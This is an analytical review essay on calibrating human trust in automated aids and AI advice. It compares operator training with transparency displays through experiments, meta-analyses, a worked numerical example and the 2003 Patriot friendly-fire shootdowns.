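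Before the trials, the aviators completed a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation. After each trial, they filled in a 12-item checklist about their trust in this system. Those who generally trusted automation more reported more trust in this system. But neither questionnaire predicted how long aviators left the system on, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they followed the prompts.

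The task mattered far more. The 17 aviators each completed four trials, which gave them 68 chances in total to hand over each task unprompted. They handed over resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload as high. Someone doing four tasks at once may hand over the one that needs constant attention without having a high opinion of the machine, and a remedy that improved that opinion might not change what they hand over.

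With only 17 people, a simple correlation between trust and use had to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate link. Muir and Moray found a link in the pasteurisation plant, where participants had only one pump to think about.

The aviators' use of the automation was no better calibrated than the trust they reported in questionnaires. They used it about as much when it was 70 percent reliable as when it was 90 percent reliable. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough. Each additional 10 percent of the time with the automation on was associated with 1.06 more points on the task, but the aviators chose when to use it, so some of that association may reflect when they chose to use it rather than the help it gave. A course or display that raised their trust scores without changing their use would have gained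 none of those points.

### When knowing why a system errs raises trust too far

The experiments closest to the question of broken trust are more than twenty years old. For *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues ran three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students used an automated aid to help them judge whether a camouflaged soldier was present in slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army base.

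Students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. Those who knew why trusted the aid more and relied on it more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

Advocates of training and advocates of transparency could both claim this result. The explanation described the aid's general weaknesses, so it was closer to a short lesson than to a display of the reasons for each output. It changed behaviour as well as attitudes, which many later explanations have not done. For operators who had given up on a good aid, it did what trust repair is supposed to do.

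But the explanation did the same for aids that didn't deserve it, probably because knowing the cause of an error makes it easier to excuse, whether or not it makes the next one easier to spot. An operator who learns that shadows cause some of the camera's false reports may excuse them, but to know which reports to reject, the operator also needs to see when there is a shadow in the picture. This is an argument for teaching situations that operators can recognise on the job, rather than causes alone.

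### Explanations from AI models

Research on AI advice has found the same problem. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes two such experiments. In the first, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021), explanations made people agree more with an AI system's recommendations whether or not they were correct. A later experiment by Kim and colleagues found much the same for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, although showing sources, or inconsistencies in the answer, reduced reliance on wrong ones.

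*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contrasts Bansal's result with 2023 work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations seemed to help people use AI support more efficiently.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. People did better when they had AI answers with explanations than when they had no help. But in comparisons involving 7,706 participants, explanations added only a small gain over the AI's answers alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

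In a larger meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested whether people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone. Across 74 studies, the combination did worse on average, and explanations did not reverse that. The comparison is demanding, and it doesn't show whether people relied on the AI too much or too little. When the AI is the better of the two, the team does worse than the AI if people override too many of its right answers, and it can do better only if they also correct some of the wrong ones.

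Palod and colleagues measured the two mistakes separately. They showed each of 125 high school graduates eight answers by the language model DeepSeek R1 to maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. Most participants could not solve the problems themselves but knew enough to follow an explanation. They earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. Each person saw one of five kinds of support.

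| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Model's full reasoning text | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. The one-sided argument did persuade people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. But people who saw the full reasoning text accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and they judged as accurately as those who saw both sides. Even people who saw only the summary accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Each acceptance rate rests on only about 100 judgements,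 so the fall in wrong answers accepted from 54 to 47 percent could easily be chance. Giving both sides is promising because people who saw them accepted wrong answers least often, which matters most when errors are dangerous.

The experiment shows more convincingly that people's opinions of an explanation reveal little about how well it helps them judge answers. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful 83 percent of the time and the full reasoning text only 57 percent of the time, although they judged slightly better with the reasoning text. When people found the reasoning text helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 percent and judged 67 percent correctly. Most of the answers that came with reasoning they found unhelpful were wrong, so people were noticing a real problem.

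Better-calibrated trust doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which showing the AI's confidence calibrated people's trust without making their decisions more accurate. People couldn't tell right outputs from wrong ones when the AI's confidence was the same for both. The pilots with the de-icing system flew better with confidence information, but they could also watch how the aircraft responded.

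### When explanations help people catch errors

Checking advice takes effort, and people weigh that effort against how much a right answer matters to them. Raees and Papangelis give the example of someone who will check the tone of an AI-drafted email to their boss but won't check an AI's classification of a tweet's mood. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes a mistake easy to find, as when participants choosing unmanned vehicles could compare the aid's storm symbols with the map. If checking the explanation is as much work as doing the task, people will tend to accept the answer or ignore the explanation.

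Three experiments by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, fit this account. In the first, 27 people tried to work out the missing panel in visual patterns. They answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer at each stage. Accuracy rose from 37 to 50 percent when they saw the AI's answer and was 49 percent after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose significantly when they saw the explanation.

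In the second experiment, 100 people each solved ten such puzzles, either alone or with one of four kinds of AI support. The AI was right on six of the ten, so anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 60 percent. The groups with AI support scored between 54 and 61 percent, with no significant differences between them. People who read a language model's explanation corrected 16 percent of the AI's errors, compared with 38 percent for those who saw the AI's probability for each option, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

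People did not use all the useful information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues afterwards evaluated a rule that used the AI's answer whenever its top choice was well ahead of its second, and the person's answer otherwise. The rule would have scored about 70 percent, compared with 61 percent for the people themselves. No one has yet tried it on a new group.

In the third experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and here a language model's explanations worked well. The AI was again right on six of ten questions. People who saw only its answers accepted 63 percent of the right ones and corrected 28 percent of the wrong ones. With the model's explanations, they accepted 89 percent and corrected 48 percent. Their overall accuracy rose from 49 to 73 percent, well above the 60 percent they would have scored by accepting every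 answer. Explanations written by human experts helped less, and probabilities did not help overall.

This is wiser reliance, and a trust questionnaire would not have detected it, because trust ratings did not differ significantly between the kinds of support. The most likely reason the results differed from those for the puzzles is that an LSAT question is itself an argument in words, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text, whereas someone reading about a visual pattern has to translate the words back into shapes. But the explanations also came from different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles and the newer ChatGPT-5 for the LSAT, and the newer model's explanations may have been better. Even then, people failed to correct more than half of ChatGPT-5's errors.

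Learning how the advice turned out may be just as important. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants had been right. Only ten studies gave that feedback in any condition.

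When people received explanations but no feedback on results, the human–AI team did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or AI alone; when they received both, it did 0.30 better. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can learn from results how much to trust them.

The positive figure is uncertain because it comes from only 24 comparisons and its margin of error includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so some other feature of the studies with feedback may explain the difference. If the pattern is real, though, much of the research has tested explanations under conditions that made them look less useful than they are. It would also mean that explanations help operators less when their systems don't show them how things turned out.

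### Correcting trust while people work

A more ambitious approach is to detect miscalibrated trust and correct it as it happens. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) tried this with 15 people who used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks. Without their knowledge, an observer sometimes planted flaws in the chatbot's answers or prompted it to correct or explain itself. The software kept running scores of each person's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness, and classed people as over-trusting when their trust score exceeded the trustworthiness score by more than a small margin.

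When the software detected over-trust, it displayed a warning to verify the output carefully. The warning alone left the person's trust score unchanged in 21 of 26 cases. Trust scores also stayed the same after 16 of the 25 planted flaws.

Correcting an answer narrowed the gap between the two scores in all six cases where people trusted the chatbot too much, while adding an explanation narrowed it in one of four. But a correction automatically raised the chatbot's own score, so the gap could narrow without the person becoming any more careful. In three of the six cases, the person's trust went up. Explanations also raised trust in three of the four cases. This resembles the 2003 result with the camouflaged soldiers, but four cases are far too few to confirm it.

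The trust score combines reliance and attitude, so a change in it could reflect either. About 85 percent of the weight in each update came from whether the person accepted the chatbot's answer, and the rest came from ratings. The chatbot's starting score came from a general knowledge benchmark, so the software classed every participant as under-trusting before they had done anything. Ding and colleagues present the study as a trial of the software and do not claim that its prompts improved calibration. The study can't show whether people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

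### Holding training to the same standard

Training has no better record than transparency at improving performance. Neither Masalonis's trained controllers nor the drone teams given calibration training performed significantly better overall, and training helped people rerouting flights around storms perform significantly better only when they were busy.

A fair test of a training course would count the correct and incorrect outputs operators accept before and after it, with separate counts for situations where they were taught the system is reliable and where they were taught it is not. For example, operators who learned that a camera is reliable in clear weather but not in fog would accept more of its outputs in clear weather and fewer in fog. If they accepted more in both, the course would have restored their trust without teaching them when to rely on the camera.

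## Which remedy does better, and under what conditions

Few experiments have tested both operator training and transparency, and their results seem to conflict. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers taught. Some lessons explained how a system works in general, others described the patterns it had learned, and only a few covered the situations in which it goes wrong.

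### Experiments that tested both

In the clearest comparison, *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2023), 410 people went on a virtual mushroom hunt with an app that identified species from photographs. They had to pick the edible mushrooms and leave the poisonous ones, and all the species were easily confused with others. The app used a real image-recognition model, which the researchers had made sure was inaccurate enough to misidentify some of the mushrooms.

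Half of the participants first received a lesson on how the AI worked. Half of each group saw explanations with every identification: photographs of similar mushrooms that the model could recognize, and a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced it. People who saw explanations made more correct decisions and trusted the AI more appropriately. The lesson had no significant effect on performance.

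Explanations worked better than a lesson. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, the team's own account of the project, describes the lesson as basic information about how the AI worked in general. Advocates of situation-specific training have a different kind of lesson in mind. Someone who has learned how image recognition works still doesn't know which mushrooms the app tends to confuse. People who already knew more about AI or about mushrooms also did no better.

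The explanatory photographs and heatmaps improved decisions even though everyone could also see the app's confidence in each possible species, as a percentage.

The team then dropped the lesson, because it had not worked, and repeated the experiment at an arts festival, where visitors searched an artificial forest for model mushrooms and scanned them with a tablet. Among the 328 visitors with usable data, explanations again improved decisions, but this time they did not significantly change trust (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making*). As in the study of people choosing unmanned vehicles, people could use the system better without thinking more highly of it.

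Instruction did better in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), in which online workers tried to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fakes written by people who had only imagined a stay. A simple model could do this with 86 percent accuracy. Each of the three experiments had 480 people, who judged 20 reviews apiece.

In the first experiment, people judged whether reviews were genuine or fake without live help. Those who had taken a short tutorial were right about 60 percent of the time. They did better than people with no tutorial, but the difference was significant for only two of the five tutorials. In the second experiment, everyone took a tutorial and most people also had live help. Accuracy rose from about 60 to about 70 percent when coloured highlights showed which words suggested a genuine review and which a fake. Highlights that marked the important words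 without showing which verdict they supported made no significant difference.

The third experiment tested the two remedies in every combination. Some people had a tutorial and some didn't, and everyone saw one of three kinds of highlight. The tutorial improved accuracy with every kind of highlight, but the choice of highlight mattered more. It accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in people's scores, compared with 5 percent for the tutorial.

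These tutorials didn't teach people where the model fails, either. The model had classified all ten practice reviews correctly, so people learned its patterns without seeing any of its mistakes. Lai and colleagues think the tutorials failed to establish proper trust in the model, and they recommend covering its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

People still relied too little on the model under both remedies. In the second experiment, some people saw the model's answer as well as the coloured highlights, and one group was also told that the model was about 86 percent accurate. None of these groups did significantly better than people who had only the coloured highlights. People who saw the model's answers could have scored about 86 percent by accepting all of them, and only 26 of the 320 people with coloured highlights beat the model.

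A more accurate system can be worse at helping people who have to make the decision themselves, which complicates the case for putting performance first. In one experiment, a more advanced model was right 91 percent of the time, but its highlights helped people less than those of a simpler model. Participants saw only the highlights, so they couldn't benefit from the better model by accepting its answers.

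### Advance warning about a malfunction

The treatment in the second study of *The more you know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2019) was closer to situation-specific training, though the study is sometimes counted as evidence for transparency. In it, 47 people used a simulated self-driving car on a motorway. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned partway through, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

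Some drivers had learned beforehand that large reflective white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors. They had also had detailed instruction about the emergency stop and experienced one in practice. The others knew only that the car would go into a safe mode if it malfunctioned.

Among the 11 drivers who experienced the malfunction without this preparation, average trust fell from 5.6 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale. Among the 12 who had been prepared, it fell only from 5.8 to 5.7. Learning about the weakness had not significantly lowered their initial trust, though people often worry that such training will.

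The effect of knowing the cause of a malfunction is hard to separate from the effect of practising the emergency stop. In the team's first study, everyone practised a malfunction without learning its cause, and trust still fell from 5.7 to 5.1 among those whose car later malfunctioned. This suggests that practice alone was not enough, though the comparison is between small groups from separate experiments.

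The unprepared drivers' trust was nearly back to its earlier level one overtaking manoeuvre after the malfunction, and by the end it was about the same as that of the prepared drivers. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, also found that trust in an automated car fell immediately after a failure and then fully recovered. In a simulator, advance warning may only prevent a short dip in trust. It could matter more on the road, where a driver who switches the automation off during the dip might never switch it on again.

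### Keeping distrust in the right place

One experiment combined the two remedies to stop distrust from spreading. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (De Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) summarises this work by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, in which people supervised four drones. Each drone had software that identified targets, and people could check the image before deciding whether the software was right. All four drones were always right for some participants, while for others one was right only 70 percent of the time.

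Participants who did not receive information about the drones' accuracy trusted all four about equally, even when one was faulty. Those who received it trusted the faulty drone much less, checked its work more often, and made more accurate decisions. But their distrust extended to the three perfect drones, which they checked more often and trusted less than people who knew that all four of their drones were perfect did. *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (2016) had reported the same side effect.

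De Visser and colleagues then added scenario-based training. They reported that people who had both the training and the accuracy information had the best checking rates and response times. This is the most direct support for combining the remedies, although their short summary doesn't establish how much the training contributed.

Experience may also keep distrust of one machine from spreading to others. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a simulation in which one unreliable drone did not significantly lower experienced pilots' trust in the reliable ones. However, expertise in a job is different from instruction about a system. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online, using AI advice with several kinds of explanation. With some kinds of explanation, the tutors were more likely to reject good advice.

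### A worked example

The tasks and lessons in these experiments differed too much to show which remedy is better in general. An invented example can help show what each remedy has to achieve.

Suppose an operator uses an automated aid in 1,000 cases. The aid is right in 98 percent of the 900 ordinary cases and half of the 100 unusual ones, so it gives 932 right outputs and 68 wrong ones. Working alone, the operator is right 80 percent of the time. Assume this rate is the same for ordinary and unusual cases, and whether or not the aid is right.

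An operator who always relies on the aid gets 932 cases right, while one who abandons it after a bad experience gets 800. If a course teaches the operator to recognise the unusual cases and handle them alone, the total is 962 correct, with 882 from the aid and 80 from the operator.

The result with a display depends on how well it helps the operator tell good outputs from bad. Let c be the share of wrong outputs that the operator rejects, and f the share of right outputs. After rejecting a wrong output, the operator has an 80 percent chance of getting the case right, so these rejections add 0.8 × 68 × c correct decisions. After rejecting a right output, the operator has a 20 percent chance of getting the case wrong, so these rejections lose 0.2 × 932 × f. The total is:

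932 + 54.4c − 186.4f

| What the operator does | Correct decisions | Wrong outputs accepted | Operator's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always relies on the aid | 932 | 68 | 0 |
| Abandons the aid | 800 | 0 | 200 |
| Relies on it only in ordinary cases | 962 | 18 | 20 |
| Uses a display (c = 0.7, f = 0.05) | 961 | 20 | 19 |
| Uses a display (c = 0.7, f = 0.15) | 942 | 20 | 37 |

The better display and the course do almost equally well because both are ways of rejecting outputs. An operator who handles every unusual case alone rejects 50 of the 68 wrong outputs (74 percent) and 50 of the 932 right ones (5 percent).

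Needless rejections matter a great deal because there are almost 14 right outputs for every wrong one. A display does better than always relying on the automation only if c is more than about 3.4 times f. Even if the display never led the operator to reject a right output, it would have to expose 55 percent of the wrong ones to match the course.

But the course's total of 962 depends on the generous assumption that the operator recognises every unusual case. If the operator misses 20 percent of them and mistakes 5 percent of ordinary cases for unusual ones, the total falls to about 948.

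Real displays vary widely. The fuller display in the unmanned vehicle experiment, with c at 0.65 and f at roughly 0.06, would give about 956 correct decisions here. The language model's full reasoning text, with c at 0.46 and f at 0.25, would give about 910, worse than always relying. (That comparison is a little unfair, since the model was wrong half the time and its readers had more reason to be suspicious.)

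The operator's own opinions also affect c and f. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with help from AI systems missed only 3.9 percent of their chances to benefit from correct advice, but 64.5 percent when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject advice they should have accepted. A display that helps a modest operator could therefore harm an overconfident one.

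### When the operator is weaker or the errors are worse

The assumption that operators are equally good in all cases favours the course, which helps only if the operator does better than the aid in the unusual cases. If the operator handled those cases alone and were right only 50 percent of the time, there would be 932 correct decisions, the same as always relying on the aid. The better display would give about 950, because the operator would still accept most of the aid's correct outputs in those cases and would guess less often.

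Counting correct decisions also treats all mistakes as equally bad. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a paper on community health workers in India, argues that they are not. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and colleagues, but one who acts on an incorrect answer may give a patient the wrong dose.

If accepting a wrong output did three times as much harm as one of the operator's own errors, always relying on the aid would do slightly more harm than abandoning it (68 × 3 = 204, against 200). An operator who gives up on a fairly accurate system may therefore be acting sensibly. But the course would still do far less harm than either, with a total of 74. It would remain better than abandoning the aid until a wrong output was ten times as harmful as an operator's error.

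### Clustered errors and visible signs

Training is a good remedy when the aid's failures cluster in situations an operator can recognise. If the aid made the same 68 errors but scattered them evenly, so that it was right 93 percent of the time in every kind of case, a course could no longer help, because the operator would not do better alone in any of them. The better display would still give 961 correct decisions.

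Transparency suits scattered failures if they leave signs an operator can see. Without such signs, a suspicious operator rejects right and wrong outputs at the same rate. For every 10 percent of outputs rejected this way, the operator makes about 13 fewer correct decisions.

The mushroom team's third study, *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues), supports this condition. It compared three kinds of explanation in an experiment with 501 people. Photographs of similar mushrooms generally helped most, but all three kinds seemed especially effective when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong identification or believe a right one. For example, a heatmap that highlights the forest floor instead of the mushroom gives people good reason to doubt the app.

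A sign is useful only if operators read it correctly. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the features of explanations that made people trust an answer differed from those that predicted whether it was right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* similarly distinguishes merely fluent explanations from those that can help by bringing out informative differences between a person's reasoning and a model's.

The obstacle-spotting camera can fail in both ways. A short course would prepare operators for its errors in fog, and the outline on the screen would show them scattered errors, such as the one involving the bridge's shadow.

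Suppose that a knock has slightly shifted the lens, so that the camera sometimes misjudges distances in any weather while the picture looks normal. Training can't help because there is no situation to recognise, and the display can't help because it looks the same whether the distance is right or wrong. The owner has to repair the camera or add another sensor to check it. The case for putting performance first is strongest here, but improving performance can also do at least as well as the other remedies where they work. In the worked example, raising the aid's accuracy in unusual cases from 50 to 80 percent would give 962 correct decisions, as many as the course.

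Time pressure also favours training, as it did in the experiment on rerouting flights around storms. A display's f might rise from 0.05 in a quiet control room to 0.15 during an emergency, which would remove most of the display's advantage over always relying on the aid.

### Systems that keep changing

A training course describes a system as it was when the course was written. This is a minor problem for a pump that behaves the same way for twenty years, but a serious one for an AI model that developers update often, because an update can remove a familiar weakness and introduce a new one elsewhere.

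Suppose an update raises the aid's accuracy in the 100 unusual cases from 50 to 90 percent, but lowers it to 50 percent in 100 cases that used to be ordinary. An untrained operator who always relied on the aid would now get 924 cases right. One who followed the old course would do worse, getting 914 right, because they would work alone where the aid had improved and trust it where it had become less accurate. An operator who followed a revised course would get 954 right.

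An operator who was taught that the aid was safe in ordinary cases, and then saw it fail in them, would have reason to doubt both the aid and the instructor, and might also lose trust in the course.

A display can adapt to an update more easily because it describes the current output. If operators still rejected 70 percent of wrong outputs and 5 percent of right ones, they would get about 957 cases right after the update, without retraining. But an update can also change what the displayed cues mean. An operator who had learned that the aid was usually right when it reported at least 90 percent confidence would have to relearn how confidence relates to accuracy if the new version was more prone to overstate its confidence.

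A language model's written reasoning may leave out what actually drove its answer, so an operator could read every step carefully and find no sign of the error. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, by contrast, the explanations contained useful signs but people trusted the wrong ones. Better design or instruction might teach people to notice the right signs, but can't help when the explanation omits them.

### Combining the two

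Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, propose using both remedies when certifying military systems. Engineers normally verify software by testing it thoroughly before anyone uses it. That becomes impractical for a system that learns and makes its own decisions, because nobody can test every situation it might meet. Lyons and colleagues suggest using transparency to verify that a system deserves trust, and scenario-based training to validate that judgement in a wide range of conditions.

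Lyons and colleagues divide the information an operator needs into several parts, including the system's purpose, its progress on the task, what it detects in its surroundings, how it analyses information and its share of the teamwork. Some of this belongs on a display, as when a satellite navigation device shows the driver's position on the route and indicates that it has lost its signal. But details of how a system analyses information and why it might make an error could overload a busy operator, so Lyons and colleagues think these are probably best taught in training.

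Training suits information that changes slowly, such as the system's purpose and its typical weaknesses, because operators can learn it in advance. Information that changes from minute to minute, such as the state of the system's sensors, has to be on the screen.

The training would consist of increasingly difficult scenarios. Trainees would see the system do some tasks well and others badly, and work with it when communications were poor or its sensors gave conflicting information. At first, the instructors might slow the scenario down, point out important details or offer hints, then withdraw this help as trainees improved. They could also show trainees a running record of how reliable the system had been. In debriefings, trainees could ask the system why it made its decisions, so they would learn to use its explanations while learning where it fails.

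The worked example suggests that one advantage of this combination is that training can show operators when a display is worth reading. Suppose an operator uses the original aid with a very good display, and rejects 90 percent of wrong outputs and 5 percent of right ones when reading it. Reading the display in all 1,000 cases gives about 972 correct decisions. Reading it only in the 100 unusual cases, and accepting the aid's output in the rest, gives about 968 with a tenth as much reading.

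Combining training with a weaker display can make decisions worse. If the operator rejects only 70 percent of wrong outputs, using the aid and the display in the 100 unusual cases gives 77 or 78 correct decisions, slightly fewer than the 80 the operator would get by ignoring both. Designers therefore need to measure how well operators do with the display in the situations where the course teaches them to use it.

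Lyons and colleagues made a proposal and did not run an experiment, so the evidence for it has to come from studies like the one with four drones. Because systems change, they propose testing a system throughout its working life to find out how and when it fails. Such tests could show which lessons an update had made obsolete, but someone would still have to rewrite the course and retrain every operator before the next update.

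## What experience with fielded systems shows

Most of the experiments had students, online workers or other novices use a simulated system for a few hours at most. Professionals may use the same machine for years, and their misjudgements can kill people. Konaev and colleagues found that few American military programmes on autonomy or AI study trust directly, and they call for more research under operational conditions. Much of the evidence on professionals therefore comes from accident inquiries and a few small studies.

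An inquiry can establish what error trained people made and what they had learned beforehand, but not how much each remedy would have helped. After an accident, an organisation tends to change the software, displays, training and rules together, leaving no comparable group unchanged. The first explanation can also be wrong. The US Navy initially blamed the crew when the USS *John McCain* hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, but *Machine Failing* (2024) reports that later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software.

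### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer and fires missiles at those classified as hostile. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

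The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait at night. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The aircraft did not answer an electronic request to identify itself. The battery's crew fired in self-defence, and both airmen died.

The British inquiry found many contributory factors, listed in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world, rather than those Iraq was likely to use, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery lacked one of the sets of codes for identifying coalition aircraft. Its crew also had a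 poor picture of the surrounding airspace because some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

Training was another factor. Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had practised recognising generic threats, but not identifying false alarms or the specific threats from Iraq. If the crew that fired on the Tornado had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the time as less than ten seconds. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's efforts to make Patriot operators more vigilant after the shootdowns.

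The American investigation concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) from DVIDS, the US military's news service. So the crew erred by doing what the Army had taught them.

The second shootdown happened despite a precaution that units adopted after the loss of the Tornado. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they kept their launchers on standby so that they could leave Patriot in automatic mode and still take a second look before it fired. When radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, the officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for the false target, its missile found and destroyed a US Navy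 F/A-18.

The officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. Being on standby had made the crews feel safer, but it hadn't helped them understand the system.

### What investigators said about trust

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's displays, software and operating rules suited a heavy missile attack better than the war in Iraq, and that operators had learned to trust the software. According to Hawley, the Army's own inquiry criticised "rote drills" and a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". In an earlier briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army said that officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

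The strongest evidence for situation-specific training is that the Army knew before the war that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, because it had done so in a series of field tests. Hawley reports that developers did not fully fix the problem and that operators' training never covered it. The crews still believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

Better displays might have helped too. A 2005 article in MIT Technology Review says Patriot showed operators the computer's conclusions as icons. Operators couldn't tell from an anti-radiation missile icon that the computer's criteria were loose enough to fit a friendly jet.

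The numbers also show why an overall reliability figure could have misled the crews. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two of them, or one in 20,500. On that measure it almost never made a mistake. But American Patriot units engaged only 11 targets in the whole war, nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of their engagements were errors. An operator deciding whether to fire needs to know the second figure. (The first is only a rough guide, since some flights never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several.)

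The crews trusted Patriot too much, so the case tests whether training and displays can calibrate trust, not whether they can repair it. The Air Force, however, lost trust in Patriot. After the second shootdown, it barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile lands, so in Hawley's view the decision removed Patriot from combat.

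But Patriot was good at stopping ballistic missiles. It had engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. The Air Force's restriction prevented more friendly-fire deaths, but it also gave up most of this protection. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down. The restriction was still in place in 2017.

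### What the Army changed

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot, and said this would require changes to software, displays and training. One result was a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). When it is on, Patriot can't engage a target until an operator explicitly agrees. It has the same effect as putting the launchers on standby, without the drawbacks.

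The Army also added more oversight of decisions to fire Patriot missiles and included incidents like those of 2003 in its courses. Trainees now learn how to query the system to confirm or reject its identification of a target. This combines training with transparency, because the course gives operators a reason to doubt the computer and the system lets them check it. But Hawley thinks the most important change may have been that the Army accepted that Patriot is not always right.

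Hawley's team was mildly surprised to find that each design change led to new procedures, which operators then had to learn. New controls therefore did not reduce the need for training, and better design and better training were less separate than the team had assumed.

The Army was slower to change how it trained operators. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School tried a programme of deliberate practice, with expert operators as instructors, in an operational Patriot unit. The results were positive, and the Army let units acquire the extra training equipment, but it did little to adopt the teaching method. As of 2017, courses were not much longer than before, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became fully proficient.

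There is little sign that the changes solved the problem. In a field test of new Patriot software in 2006, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. Similar incidents continued in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for. This fits the spacecraft simulation, in which practice with one kind of failure did not prepare students for another.

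After a later upgrade, the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, found that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' capabilities and training. In 2013, DOT&E reported that training was still inadequate for complex engagements, as it had been in two earlier tests. The Army had transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators just before the test. In 2017, DOT&E still listed better training among its unfinished recommendations. A year later, it found that the long-standing shortfalls had continued and that new problems had appeared in how people and the system worked together.

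The Army never adopted the training that Hawley's team recommended, so these results don't show that good training fails. They do show how hard it can be for a large organisation to deliver good training. Training has to work again with every new crew, whereas a software change reaches every battery that installs it.

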